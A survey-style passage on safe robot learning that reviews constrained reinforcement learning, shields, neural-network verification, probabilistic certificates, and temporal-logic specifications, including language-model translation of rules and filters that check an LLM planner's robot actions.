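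ACQL does not prevent violations during training either. Its safety estimate is unreliable at first, and on 10 per cent of steps, or about 100 in a 1,000-step episode, the robot takes a random action without checking the estimate.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a UR5e robot arm to three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. They then ran it successfully on the physical arm, but give no success rate for those runs. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, so the trial shows that the planned movements work on real hardware, but not how well the policy works with an inaccurate model.

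### Keeping a robot from undoing its own work

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also learns which actions are safe, but for robots that switch between several policies. A behaviour tree selects the policy according to the situation. A warehouse robot, for example, may have separate policies for moving, grasping an item and placing it. If the moving policy drops the item, the robot has to go back and grasp it again. A progress constraint therefore blocks actions that would undo a completed step.

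As with the braking robot, the constraint has to account for where the robot's current state can lead. In a simple test world, a slope led down into an unsafe region, and a robot on the slope could not control its movement. The learned estimator marked the slope as off limits too, although the rule mentioned only the region below it.

The policy for reaching the goal in this world never broke the rule while it was learning. However, the estimator had learned from data that the robot collected earlier, while training another policy to get out of the unsafe region, so the robot had already been in danger. For the warehouse, training the first estimator took 5 million steps of experience from an unconstrained robot, compared with 100 million for the policy.

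### Constraints in training or added afterwards

The warehouse experiment also tested whether a designer can leave the constraints out of training and add them to the finished policies. The table shows the results of 1,000 test episodes for each method. The last two columns give the share of episodes with at least one violation:

| Training | Constraints in the test | Success | Lost the item | Unsafe near the forklift |
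|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | no | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraints | yes | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalties for violations | no | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalties for violations | yes | 82% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Constraints on actions | yes | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding constraints after the robot had trained without them nearly eliminated lost items, but its success rate fell from 78 to 44 per cent, and the share of episodes in which it ran out of time rose from 3 to 31 per cent. Rietz and colleagues explain that a policy may have learned to finish its job in a way that the constraints forbid, such as dropping the item from too high. Once the filter blocks that action, the policy has no other way to finish.

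Their conclusion that constraints have to be present throughout training looks too strong given the penalty results. Robots that had trained with penalties lost only one percentage point of success when the constraints were added, and they committed far fewer violations. The effect of adding constraints seems to depend on how much the finished policy relies on actions that the filter will block. Training with the constraints still gave the best results in every column. It also made learning faster, because the robot didn't waste time on forbidden actions. The placing policy needed about 13 million steps instead of 22 million.

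Even with the best method, the robot was unsafe near the forklift in almost a fifth of episodes. The robot had no model of how the forklift moved, so its filter had to rely on a learned estimate.

*CarryOn* (2026), a study of robot assistants, gives stronger support for adding a filter later. Its shield checks the geometry of a finished policy's movements. In simulated tasks near obstacles and human hands, these shares of episodes included a violation:

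| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 71.1% | 22.7% |
| Policy with extra training on safe demonstrations | 52.6% | 6.1% |

The shield alone reduced violations more than the extra training alone, and the two together worked best. In a physical test, a robot that had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles present had to move it with an obstacle in the way. It completed the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none of 20 without it. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The policy had never trained with the shield, but a detour round the obstacle still led to the same goal, whereas the warehouse filter blocked the way some policies finished their task.

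The main advantage of a separate filter is that the designer can change the rules without retraining the policy. If a warehouse closes an aisle, an engineer can add it to the filter the same day. The filter also works with a policy that someone else trained. The designer can still change the rules if the policy was trained with constraints, but the policy will have adapted only to the original ones. A tighter rule may block the policy's usual method, as with the unconstrained warehouse robot. If the designer relaxes a rule, the robot stays safe but may never use the newly permitted actions, because it has not learned what they can achieve.

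## What do network verification and physical trials show?

Whether a designer trains a policy under constraints or adds a filter afterwards, someone has to check that the finished robot keeps the rule. The evidence can be a count of violations in simulation, a mathematical proof or a trial on a physical robot. Each leaves different questions open:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
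|---|---|---|
| Violation counts in simulation | how often the policy breaks the rule in situations like the simulated ones | very rare violations, and anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Proof about the network alone | that no input in a stated range produces a forbidden output | what happens after that output |
| Proof about the network and the robot's motion | that the rule holds for whole runs, always or with a stated probability | whether the model of the robot is correct |
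| Trials on hardware | that the method works with real sensors, motors and delays | rare violations, because trials are few, and other settings |

Counting violations gives little information about rare ones. If a robot completes n independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per cent, and it takes about 30,000 to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. That many runs are feasible in a fast simulator but not in a laboratory with one robot.

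Collision rates also depend on what counts as a collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. When the researchers counted only recorded contacts between robot and hazard, the share fell from 53.85 to 13.17 per cent, leaving a rate about half that under the first measure.

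Successes can be just as uncertain, because a benchmark may count a run in which the goal is met only briefly. *SPECOLA* (2026) took 47 simulated runs that a benchmark had counted as successes, let the robot continue for one more second, and used an STL formula to check whether the goal held throughout that second. It held in only 16. In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug off again.

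### Searching for a counterexample

Neural-network verification looks for violations by calculation instead of by running the robot. A verification query takes three steps:

1. Restrict the inputs to the situations that the rule covers.
2. Negate the wanted property, so that the query describes a violation.
3. Search for an input that satisfies both conditions.

If the verification program finds an input that violates the property, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range it checked. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

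As an invented example, take a network with two inputs, the distance d to an obstacle ahead and the distance g to the target, both between 0 and 1 m. It has two inner neurons of the common ReLU type, which output 0 instead of any negative value:

first neuron = d + g − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

second neuron = 1 − 4d, or 0 if that is negative

output = first neuron − second neuron

The robot moves forward if the output is above 0 and turns otherwise. The rule is that it must not move forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 m. The query therefore asks for a d of at most 0.2, any g from 0 to 1 and an output above 0. Here are three possible test inputs:

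| d | g | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | turn |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | turn |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | forward |

A tester who tried only the first two inputs would think that the network follows the rule. A verifier covers all the inputs by considering when each neuron is active. In this range the second neuron is always at least 0.2, so it is always active. If the first neuron is 0, the output is negative and the robot turns. If the first neuron is active, the output is 5d + g − 1.5, which is largest when d is 0.2 and g is 1, the counterexample in the last row.

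If the designer shortens the distance in the rule to 0.1 m, the largest possible output is 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0, so the robot never moves forward. This short calculation proves it for infinitely many inputs.

Each additional ReLU neuron can double the number of cases to verify, because it can be active or inactive. A network with 32 of these neurons has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but they still cannot verify large networks.

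### One safe decision does not make a safe run

The proof for the small network covers a single decision. Suppose a network provably brakes whenever a wall is within 0.5 m. The braking robot described earlier needs 1 m to stop, so it would still hit the wall. It should have braked several steps before the decision that the proof covers.

A proof that a robot won't collide with anything has to cover the whole loop, in which the network's action changes the robot's position and the new position becomes the next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies this loop as a main reason verifying a policy takes more than ordinary network verification.

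One way to do this is to calculate every state the robot could reach. Suppose a robot starts 1.9 to 2.1 m from a wall and moves 0.5 to 0.6 m per step. Its network stops it once it is within 0.9 m of the wall.

| Steps | Possible distances from the wall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 to 2.1 m |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.1 m |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.6 m, or 0.7 to 0.9 m |

After three steps the robot has stopped in every case, at least 0.3 m from the wall, so no run ends in a collision.

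A program that stores each set as a single box would record the last row as 0.3 to 0.9 m. This includes distances between 0.6 and 0.7 m, which the robot can't reach. Over many steps, such errors can grow until the box touches the wall, and the proof fails even though the robot is safe. Manganaris and colleagues describe tools that reduce this problem by approximating the network with polynomials instead of boxes.

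If a controller fails the check because it really is unsafe, the designer has to change it. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), uses the reachable states to work out constraints for repairing the network.

### 780 policies that looked good

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) tested how much verification can reveal about policies that do well in simulation. They trained policies for the Turtlebot3, the small wheeled robot from the scenario studies, with DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. They used 52 random seeds per algorithm and saved five versions per seed at different stages of training. All 780 policies had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of training episodes.

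The researchers then used the verifier Marabou to check six properties of each policy. Three concerned collisions with an obstacle within 18.5 cm of the robot's centre, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, when the other directions were clear. A policy violated the property if it moved forward, which would cause a collision within two steps.

The other three properties concerned endless loops, in which the robot alternates between left and right turns, keeps turning left through a full circle, or keeps turning right through one. A full circle takes 12 turns of 30 degrees, so the query has to include 12 copies of the network. The inputs to these copies must also be consistent with each other, because an obstacle can't vanish between steps. Amir and colleagues ensured this by setting the laser beams 30 degrees apart, the same angle as a turn. After a right turn, every beam but one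 repeats the reading that its neighbour had before.

The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm had a violation:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

In total, 752 of the 780 policies could drive into an obstacle when they had a clear way out, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The true numbers for full circles may be higher, because many of those searches reached the 12-hour limit. For DDQN and right-hand circles, 143 of the 260 searches ended without a result. The collision queries usually took seconds.

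These failures are compatible with a success rate of 96 per cent, which allows some collisions. As with the networks trained on scenario rules, a counterexample does not show how often a robot would encounter it.

Amir and colleagues counted a violation only when the forbidden action's score beat the others by a set margin. A policy that passed verification might therefore still choose "forward" by a smaller margin and hit the obstacle. For the collision properties, the set margin was larger than the gap between the top two scores in 75 per cent of ordinary decisions.

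Longer training did not reliably help policies avoid full circles. Amir and colleagues looked for cases in which a policy avoided them at one stage of training but not at a later one, and found 21 with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO.

They also tried a search that needs less computation, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it towards a violation. It missed about a third of the collision violations that Marabou found (it found 1,421 of 2,126), and it can never prove that a property holds.

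### Choosing between the survivors

Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues measured how cautious each one was. They used the verifier to test different distances and find the shortest at which the policy could still move forward with an obstacle straight ahead. One policy could move forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 m away, while the other never did so below 0.88 m. The less cautious policy can take shorter paths and reach targets near obstacles.

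Verification here helps designers choose among trained policies. Training produces many policies with similar success rates, and the verifier finds differences that those rates don't reflect. Verification is less useful when no policy passes, as when all 260 DDQN policies failed. The designer can then change the training. For example, using scenario rules as costs made many more Turtlebot3 networks provably comply with rules about wasted movement.

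Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot3 and report that the flaws appeared there too. They present this as a demonstration and provide a video, but do not report how many trials they ran.

### Certificates for SPECTRL tasks

A designer can also make the proof part of training. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, a method that does this for tasks written in SPECTRL. Like DIRL, CLAPS turns the task into an abstract graph and trains a policy for each edge. CLAPS proves a lower bound on each policy's success rate, which DIRL estimates from test runs.

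The proof relies on a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0. It must meet three further conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every state where the leg can start.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number above 1.
- Until the robot reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V falls on average by at least a fixed percentage per step.

Suppose λ is 10, so V is at least 10 in any unsafe state. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so it can reach 10 in at most 10 per cent of runs. Otherwise, its average would rise above 1. The robot also can't wander forever, because V keeps falling. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, or 90 per cent.

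Žikelić and colleagues prove a stronger bound. The robot needs some minimum number of steps, N, to get from the start to an unsafe state, and V shrinks on average during those steps. If γ is the factor by which V shrinks per step, the probability of success is at least

1 − γ^N / λ

In the example, γ is 0.99, and the bound rises from 90 to about 92 per cent when λ is 10, and from 99 to nearly 99.9 per cent when λ is 100. These gains matter because CLAPS multiplies the bounds of all the legs of a path.

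The test environment had nine rooms and random noise in every movement. Žikelić and colleagues first trained one policy to travel from the bottom-left room to the top-right room. It occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not find a certificate for it. CLAPS then split the journey into legs. It could not certify a complete route through the bottom-right room, but it certified another route with three legs, whose chances of success were at least 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent. The whole journey therefore succeeds at least 33 per cent of the time.

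The 33 per cent success rate is only a lower limit. A robot that succeeded that rarely would not be much use, but none of the plotted runs of the three policies touched a wall, so the true rate may be much higher. The limit may be low partly because each certificate has to cover every starting state in its region, including states where the previous leg seldom ends.

The main drawback of CLAPS is that it requires both a formula for how the robot moves and the probability distribution of the noise. As with a shield, the proof's reliability depends on the accuracy of this model. In the experiment, the robot's state was just two coordinates, yet each leg still had a time limit of four hours.

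### Checking recordings of a black box

Many robots have no such formula, and their manufacturers may keep the network secret. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators write safety rules in STL and check recorded runs against them. The regulators report how often and how badly the robot broke each rule, and the designers use the report to change the reward and retrain the policy.

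Sanano and colleagues tested this on a simulated Turtlebot3 and on the racing game Mario Kart, with 100 runs before and 100 after retraining. These are the numbers of runs that broke each rule:

| System | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot3 | return to gentle turning within 50 steps of a sharp turn | 91 | 64 |
| Turtlebot3 | reach the goal within 800 steps | 82 | 46 |
| Turtlebot3 | move away within 50 steps after coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle | 55 | 33 |
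| Mario Kart | stay below the speed limit | 70 | 17 |
| Mario Kart | return within 60 steps after leaving the track | 92 | 1 |
| Mario Kart | finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 14 | 0 |

Compliance with every rule improved after retraining, but the Turtlebot3 still broke the turning rule in almost two-thirds of runs. None of the robot's three rules directly forbids a collision. In Mario Kart, only one run still broke the track rule after retraining, but it did so as severely as the worst run before retraining.

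It is also unclear how much of the Turtlebot3's improvement came from the formal rules. The first policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and Sanano and colleagues describe it as poorly trained. Retraining added new penalties and a few hundred more episodes. Afterwards, the robot met its deadline three times as often, although the designers had not added a reward for speed. Either smoother driving or the extra training could explain this. Comparing the retrained policy with one that got the same extra training under the old reward would help to separate the effect of the new penalties from that of the training.

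Checking recordings works for a network of any size, because the program reads only the robot's movements. But it misses any violation that doesn't occur in the recordings. If a rule covers what the robot does when a child runs in front of it, and no child appears in the 100 runs, the robot passes without being tested on that rule.

Sanano and colleagues then ran both policies on a physical Turtlebot3 in a smaller arena and at half speed. The original policy often failed to reach its goal, while the retrained one succeeded, but they don't report how many trials they ran. The real robot also turned more often than the simulated one.

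### Verifying a small part of a large policy

Many newer robots interpret camera images and written instructions with foundation models, which are neural networks too large for verifiers to handle. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid this problem in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* by splitting the policy into two networks. The large network summarises the images and the instruction as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, combines this list with readings from a laser scanner and chooses the action.

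The verifier checks only the small network, but for every possible list of numbers. If the property holds, the robot will not move towards a nearby obstacle however badly the large network misreads the scene. Where the verifier can't establish the property, a shield checks the action while the robot runs. Corsi and colleagues call the whole system FEARL.

FEARL was tested on a physical Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to follow written instructions to a place in a room. The verifier had certified 77.1 per cent of the possible inputs. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes when it used the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it, which corresponds to 5 episodes in 18. If the shield had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The shield did not get the robot to its destination more often, as the success rate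 was 61.1 per cent in both cases.

The certificate gives 97.6 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs lead to a violation. That is a share of the range of possible inputs, not of operating time, so violations may be more frequent if the robot spends much of its day in an unusual part of that range. The property also covers only one decision at a time and only what the laser scanner detects. The simulated scanner used 11 beams across 180 degrees, which are about 30 cm apart at 1 m, so a table leg could stand between two of them.

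### How much hardware evidence is there?

Besides FEARL, the physical test in *CarryOn* gives the clearest comparison. A shield kept a robot from touching an obstacle as it moved a carrot, though this task was probably easy for the shield. In simulation with the same shield, violations still occurred in 17.2 per cent of episodes with one large policy and 26.1 per cent with another.

In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on formulas that were not used in its training. The robot, a UR5e arm, learned from 130 demonstrations to pick up a box of crackers and pour from it into either of two bowls. The policy proposes several short movements, a second network predicts what each will lead to, and an automaton built from the formula selects the one that makes the most progress. Two of the five formulas included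 safety rules. One required the arm to stay out of an unsafe region, and the other required it to keep the box upright until the box was near a bowl.

The arm had 20 trials on each of four formulas and five on a fifth, which required it to keep pouring left and right in turn. It completed three full rounds in each of those five trials. The method does not guarantee that the arm will satisfy a formula, and the reported success rates combine finishing the task with obeying the safety rule. In separate simulations, adding a step that adjusts each movement to fit the safety rule raised combined success on three tasks from 42, 0 and 0 per cent to 98, 82 and 98 per cent.

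Other papers show a robot following a formula but don't measure how reliably it does so. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025), for example, describes runs in which a Turtlebot3 reached a target and returned to its starting point within 30 to 65 seconds.

| Robot and task | Rule | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 2, indoor navigation | avoid obstacles | 18 episodes | 27.8% collisions without the shield, none with it |
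| Robot moving a carrot | don't touch the obstacle | 20 with the shield, 20 without | no contact-free completions without it, 20 with it |
| UR5e arm, pouring | avoid a region, or keep the box upright | 20 per formula | combined success only |
| Turtlebot3, policies chosen by verification | avoid collisions and loops | demonstration | no counts |
| Turtlebot3, retrained after checks of recordings | turning, deadline and distance rules | demonstration | no counts |
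| Turtlebot3, timed visit and return | reach a target and come back on time | demonstration | example runs |

The physical tests of ACQL and of the Turtlebot3 trained with scenario costs count as demonstrations because neither included a violation rate. Even the two best comparisons are small. The Stretch 2 had no collisions in 18 episodes, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 15 per cent.

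The 2026 survey by Manganaris and colleagues suggests that physical robots are common in some parts of the field and rare in others, though it does not count hardware trials. Researchers have used temporal logic to train real robots to pour, handle objects and walk through buildings. They have also tested monitors on real one-armed and two-armed robots. A monitor watches for errors and can stop the robot, but it does not prove anything in advance. Proofs based on reachable states have mostly covered small simulated systems, such as simplified cars and quadcopters. Most verifiers are still designed for small, simple networks, while the most capable robots now use much larger and more complicated ones.

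## Who writes the specification, and how can it be wrong?

A proof or a shield can only ensure that a robot follows the rule as written. Suppose an engineer draws region O on the quadcopter's map around a crane, and the crane later moves 20 metres. The quadcopter checks whether it is "outside O" using its position and the map. It avoids the old site and hits the crane, but still satisfies "always outside O". A shield computed from the same map would have allowed every action. It might even have pushed the quadcopter towards the crane by blocking the route through the empty region.

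The error here is in the labelling function, which still places the crane where it used to be. Measuring the distance to the crane with a laser scanner would fix this without changing the formula.

Other errors are in the text of the specification. If nobody wrote a rule about power lines, the quadcopter may fly into one however good its sensors are. Rules can also conflict, like the guard rules that together left a robot with no permitted action. A program can often detect such conflicts, but it can't find a missing rule from the text alone, because the text is still a valid specification of a different task. Automatic refinement doesn't help either, since it preserves what the user wrote.

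### Translating from English

Many people who know what a robot should do can't write temporal logic, so researchers train language models to translate for them. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on pairs of English sentences and STL formulas. The model then wrote several formulas for each sentence, and four reward models scored these for correct predicates, similarity to the original English when translated back, length, and overlap with a reference formula. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the model on the combined score.

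The table shows formula accuracy on two sets of 2,000 test sentences. KGST is an earlier method in which GPT-4 corrects a smaller model's draft.

| Translator | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on pairs only | 49.6% | 28.5% |
| KGST | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| RESTL | 68.4% | 59.9% |

This measure compares each formula with the reference token by token, so it penalises correct formulas that are written differently. The general-purpose models in the comparison are also old, and current ones may do better. But many of the errors were real. In a sample of 100 RESTL formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numbers, 15 in operators and 6 in predicates, as well as 14 redundancies.

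Their examples, which come from the model trained on pairs only, show how small a serious error can look:

- A signal had to *remain* below 0.3 for a period. The model wrote "eventually" instead of "always", so a single moment below 0.3 would be enough.
- A car had to brake if its rear radar detected an obstacle while it was in reverse. The model left out the reverse gear, so the car would also brake on a motorway when another car came up behind it.
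- A temperature had to rise above 30°C at some point between hours 2 and 4. The model required it to stay above 30°C for the whole two hours. Fang and colleagues class this as redundancy, but it changes the meaning.

All three formulas are grammatical, so a compiler would accept them. One possible safeguard is a translator that outputs no formula when its uncertainty is too high. This is the idea behind selective conformal prediction, which *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies to temporal logic.

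### Learning a rule from demonstrations

A person can also specify a task by demonstrating it. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn an automaton from demonstrations recorded as sequences of labels, such as "water, carpet, charger". Their program arranges the sequences in a tree and merges states with similar continuations, which turns the examples into a general rule. A parameter, α, controls how readily it merges states.

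In one test, a robot on a grid had to reach a charger without entering lava. If it got wet, it had to dry off on a carpet before charging. With α at 0.4, the program learned from five demonstrations that the robot must reach the charger and must dry off first. It also learned that the robot must step straight from the carpet to the charger, because every demonstration with a carpet happened to end that way. With α at 4, it merged too many states, and the resulting automaton required only that the robot reach the charger.

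Successful demonstrations don't reliably show what is forbidden. If five runs stay out of the lava, lava may be forbidden, or the demonstrator may only have had no reason to go there. Watanabe and colleagues let the designer add a safety formula. In this test, it banned lava, and it banned charging after the robot touched water until the robot had visited the carpet or waited ten steps. The program then merges two states only if they are at the same point in the safety formula's automaton. They prove that if no demonstration breaks the formula, the learned automaton never accepts a run that does. With α at 4, the same five demonstrations now produced a small automaton that included both the goal and the safety rule.

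Someone still has to write the prohibitions, but the demonstrations can supply the rest of the task. *EvoPlan* (2026) also mines a constraint in the form of an STL formula from recorded trajectories, then monitors whether a robot satisfies it.

### Asking whether a run is acceptable

People who can't write a formula may still recognise a bad run. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such judgements to choose among up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Their program finds a run that satisfies one candidate but violates another and asks the user whether that run is acceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

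Suppose a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. One candidate specification requires only that a delivery eventually follow each pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies this candidate but breaks the intended rule, so the user rejects the run and the program discards the candidate. In this example, the program needed 20 answers from the user, or 16 if the user also hinted that a delivery should follow a pickup.

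Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. It needed an average of 16.2 answers for abstract sequences of events and 12.5 for runs in simulated environments.

A less thorough version considered only the three highest-ranked rivals at a time. In the simulated environments, it found the right formula in 40 to 64 of 80 attempts, depending on the ranking. Random testing rarely exposed its mistakes, because a wrong specification can agree with the right one on almost everything a robot ordinarily does. Sixty random runs revealed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas.

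These results come from a simulated user who never made a mistake. The program discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer from a real person could eliminate the right formula. False hints also cut the success rate from 100 per cent to between 54 and 74 per cent when the program used them to narrow its search. The target formulas were short, with at most seven symbols, while the formula for the quadcopter's errand has ten by the same count. Roy and Huang leave a study with real users to future work.

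Preferences can also help correct rules a user has already written. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) uses preferences to learn how important each of the user's constraints is.

### Teaching a robot what the predicates mean

All of these methods need a labelling function. "Within 1 unit of q" is easy to program, but "holding block A" is much harder to compute from a camera image.

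Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning*, define such predicates by example. To illustrate "holding block A", a teacher closes the gripper around the block and the robot records its sensor readings. A network learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to readings like these, and this estimate replaces the reward. The paper's graph resembles the abstract graph in DIRL, but without safety conditions. The teacher also says whether test runs reached the right state, which gives the success rates needed to choose a path through the graph.

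In simulation, the robot learned to stack one block on another with a success rate of 97.5 per cent from ten examples of each stage. The same underlying method achieved 39.2 per cent with 1,000 examples of the finished stack alone. A program acted as the teacher and never gave a wrong answer. It answered 30 questions after every 100,000 training steps, so a person in its place could have to give about 3,000 answers over a full run of 10 million steps.

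The robot received lists of 55 numbers instead of images. To imitate a camera's limited view, Watson and colleagues hid the numbers for any block the camera could not have seen. Jayaraman's *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* lists safety constraints and real robots as future work.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) use images in a simple grid world. They train a network to recognise each predicate, such as "at a red object" or "at a triangle", from recorded runs with correct labels. The designer combines the predicates in a reward machine, and the robot learns from rewards based on the network's labels. One task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. Scored by the true labels, the trained policies averaged the maximum score of 1.00. In a simulated robotics task, finding and lifting a green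 box, they averaged 0.61 out of 1.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly. On the robotics tasks, the resulting policy earned a high return under this model but almost none under the true labels. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores well, even if the score comes from a learned model's errors. A labelling function may therefore be less accurate on the trained robot's behaviour than on the recordings used to test it.

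### What a wrong label does to a guarantee

When a labelling function can be wrong, a guarantee applies only to the labels. Suppose a proof shows that the labels satisfy the formula in at least 99 per cent of runs, and that all the labels are correct in at least 95 per cent of runs. The robot then satisfies the formula in at least 94 per cent of runs, because the two kinds of failure affect at most 1 + 5 = 6 per cent. A filter that made the labels satisfy the formula in every run would raise this lower bound only to 95 per cent.

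The direction of the error matters too. If the robot wrongly estimates that it is outside O, it may collide with something, whereas the opposite error may only cause a detour.

In a task with several stages, a single wrong label can have a lasting effect. If the quadcopter mistakenly registers "at q" for one step, SPECTRL's task monitor may move permanently to the next stage, and the quadcopter would fly to p without ever visiting q.

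### Checking the actions of a language model

Some robots take instructions in English, and a language model divides the job into actions such as "walk to the fridge" and "grab the salmon". Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, check each action against temporal-logic constraints before the robot carries it out:

1. A designer states the constraints in English, and a language model translates them into LTL.
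2. An expert checks the formulas, and a program combines them into one automaton.
3. When the robot's language model proposes an action, the program checks whether the automaton allows it and could still reach an accepting state afterwards.
4. If not, the program blocks the action and explains the violation to the language model, which proposes another.

The filter can also prevent the robot from stopping. In one example, the robot had put a book on a shelf and tried to finish. The constraints required it to put the mail on a table and visit the television afterwards, so the filter made it continue.

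Yang and colleagues tested the filter with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five constraints at a time. They then used a physical Spot, a four-legged robot, for two tasks with up to ten constraints. Each cell gives the share of runs that completed the task, then the share without a violation:

| | Simulation, room constraints | Simulation, object constraints | Spot |
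|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90%, 38% | 94%, 30% | – |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100%, 56% | 100%, 56% | 98%, 34% |
| Filter with unchecked formulas | 76%, 84% | 88%, 94% | – |
| Filter with expert-checked formulas | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

Every run on Spot violated at least one constraint when the prompt contained more than five and there was no filter. In three tests with contradictory instructions, where the constraints made the task impossible, the system with the filter aborted safely, while the other systems attempted the task and violated the constraints.

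The perfect safety rates in the last row are largely due to the design, in which Yang and colleagues assumed the system always knew which predicates were true. The row with unchecked formulas is more informative. Even with correct labels, mistranslated constraints led to violations in 16 and 6 per cent of runs, and the robot completed fewer tasks.

An expert has to check the translated formula for subtle differences from the original rule. Yang and colleagues illustrate their translator with the rule "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge", which the translator writes using "until". By the standard definition, "until" also requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge eventually, even if it never picks up the pie. Their formulas for Spot use "weak until", which doesn't require this.

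Later systems also check constraints outside the model that chooses the actions. *STeP* (2026) combines STL constraints with a vision-language model. In simulated manipulation tasks, it completed the task without a violation in 80 per cent of runs and broke a constraint in the other 20 per cent. Two baselines completed the task without a violation in 14 and 20 per cent of runs, and broke a constraint in 53 and 55 per cent. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses temporal-logic critics to improve a language model's plans in Minecraft and a household simulator.

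Constraints on timing seem especially hard for language models. *SafeMind* (2025) found them the most difficult kind for every agent it tested, partly because the models miscounted steps. An agent that checked its constraints just before each action had a success rate of 84 per cent on timing constraints, compared with 20.4 per cent for one of the others.

This kind of filter can enforce only the constraints someone has supplied. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds a check on the whole command before the robot starts. In its tests, constraint-based baselines approved 26 to 39 per cent of unsafe commands. Baselines that relied on a language model's judgement rejected many more unsafe commands, but also too many safe ones.

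### Can people spot a bad specification?

The safety chip relies on an expert to catch translation errors, and supporters often say that formal specifications are easy for people to inspect. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this claim on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw specifications for a team in a game of capture the flag and had to decide, for each one, whether every plan that satisfied it would win.

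Participants' average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually recognised valid specifications but usually missed those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

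Presenting the formula as indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People may therefore have more trouble working out what a specification permits than reading its symbols. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone except its authors.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), one of the few other studies, investigated misconceptions about LTL over several years, including among people with training. According to Siu and colleagues, its participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until" but were better at translating formulas into English than at writing them. This supports having a machine write the formula and an expert check it, although explaining a formula is easier than noticing what it leaves out.

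Notation can make some difference to how well people understand a specification. In a study of 25 people in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), participants understood formulas faster and more accurately when they were structured hierarchically. But the analysis excluded people who scored poorly, so it provides little evidence about readers who struggle with temporal logic.

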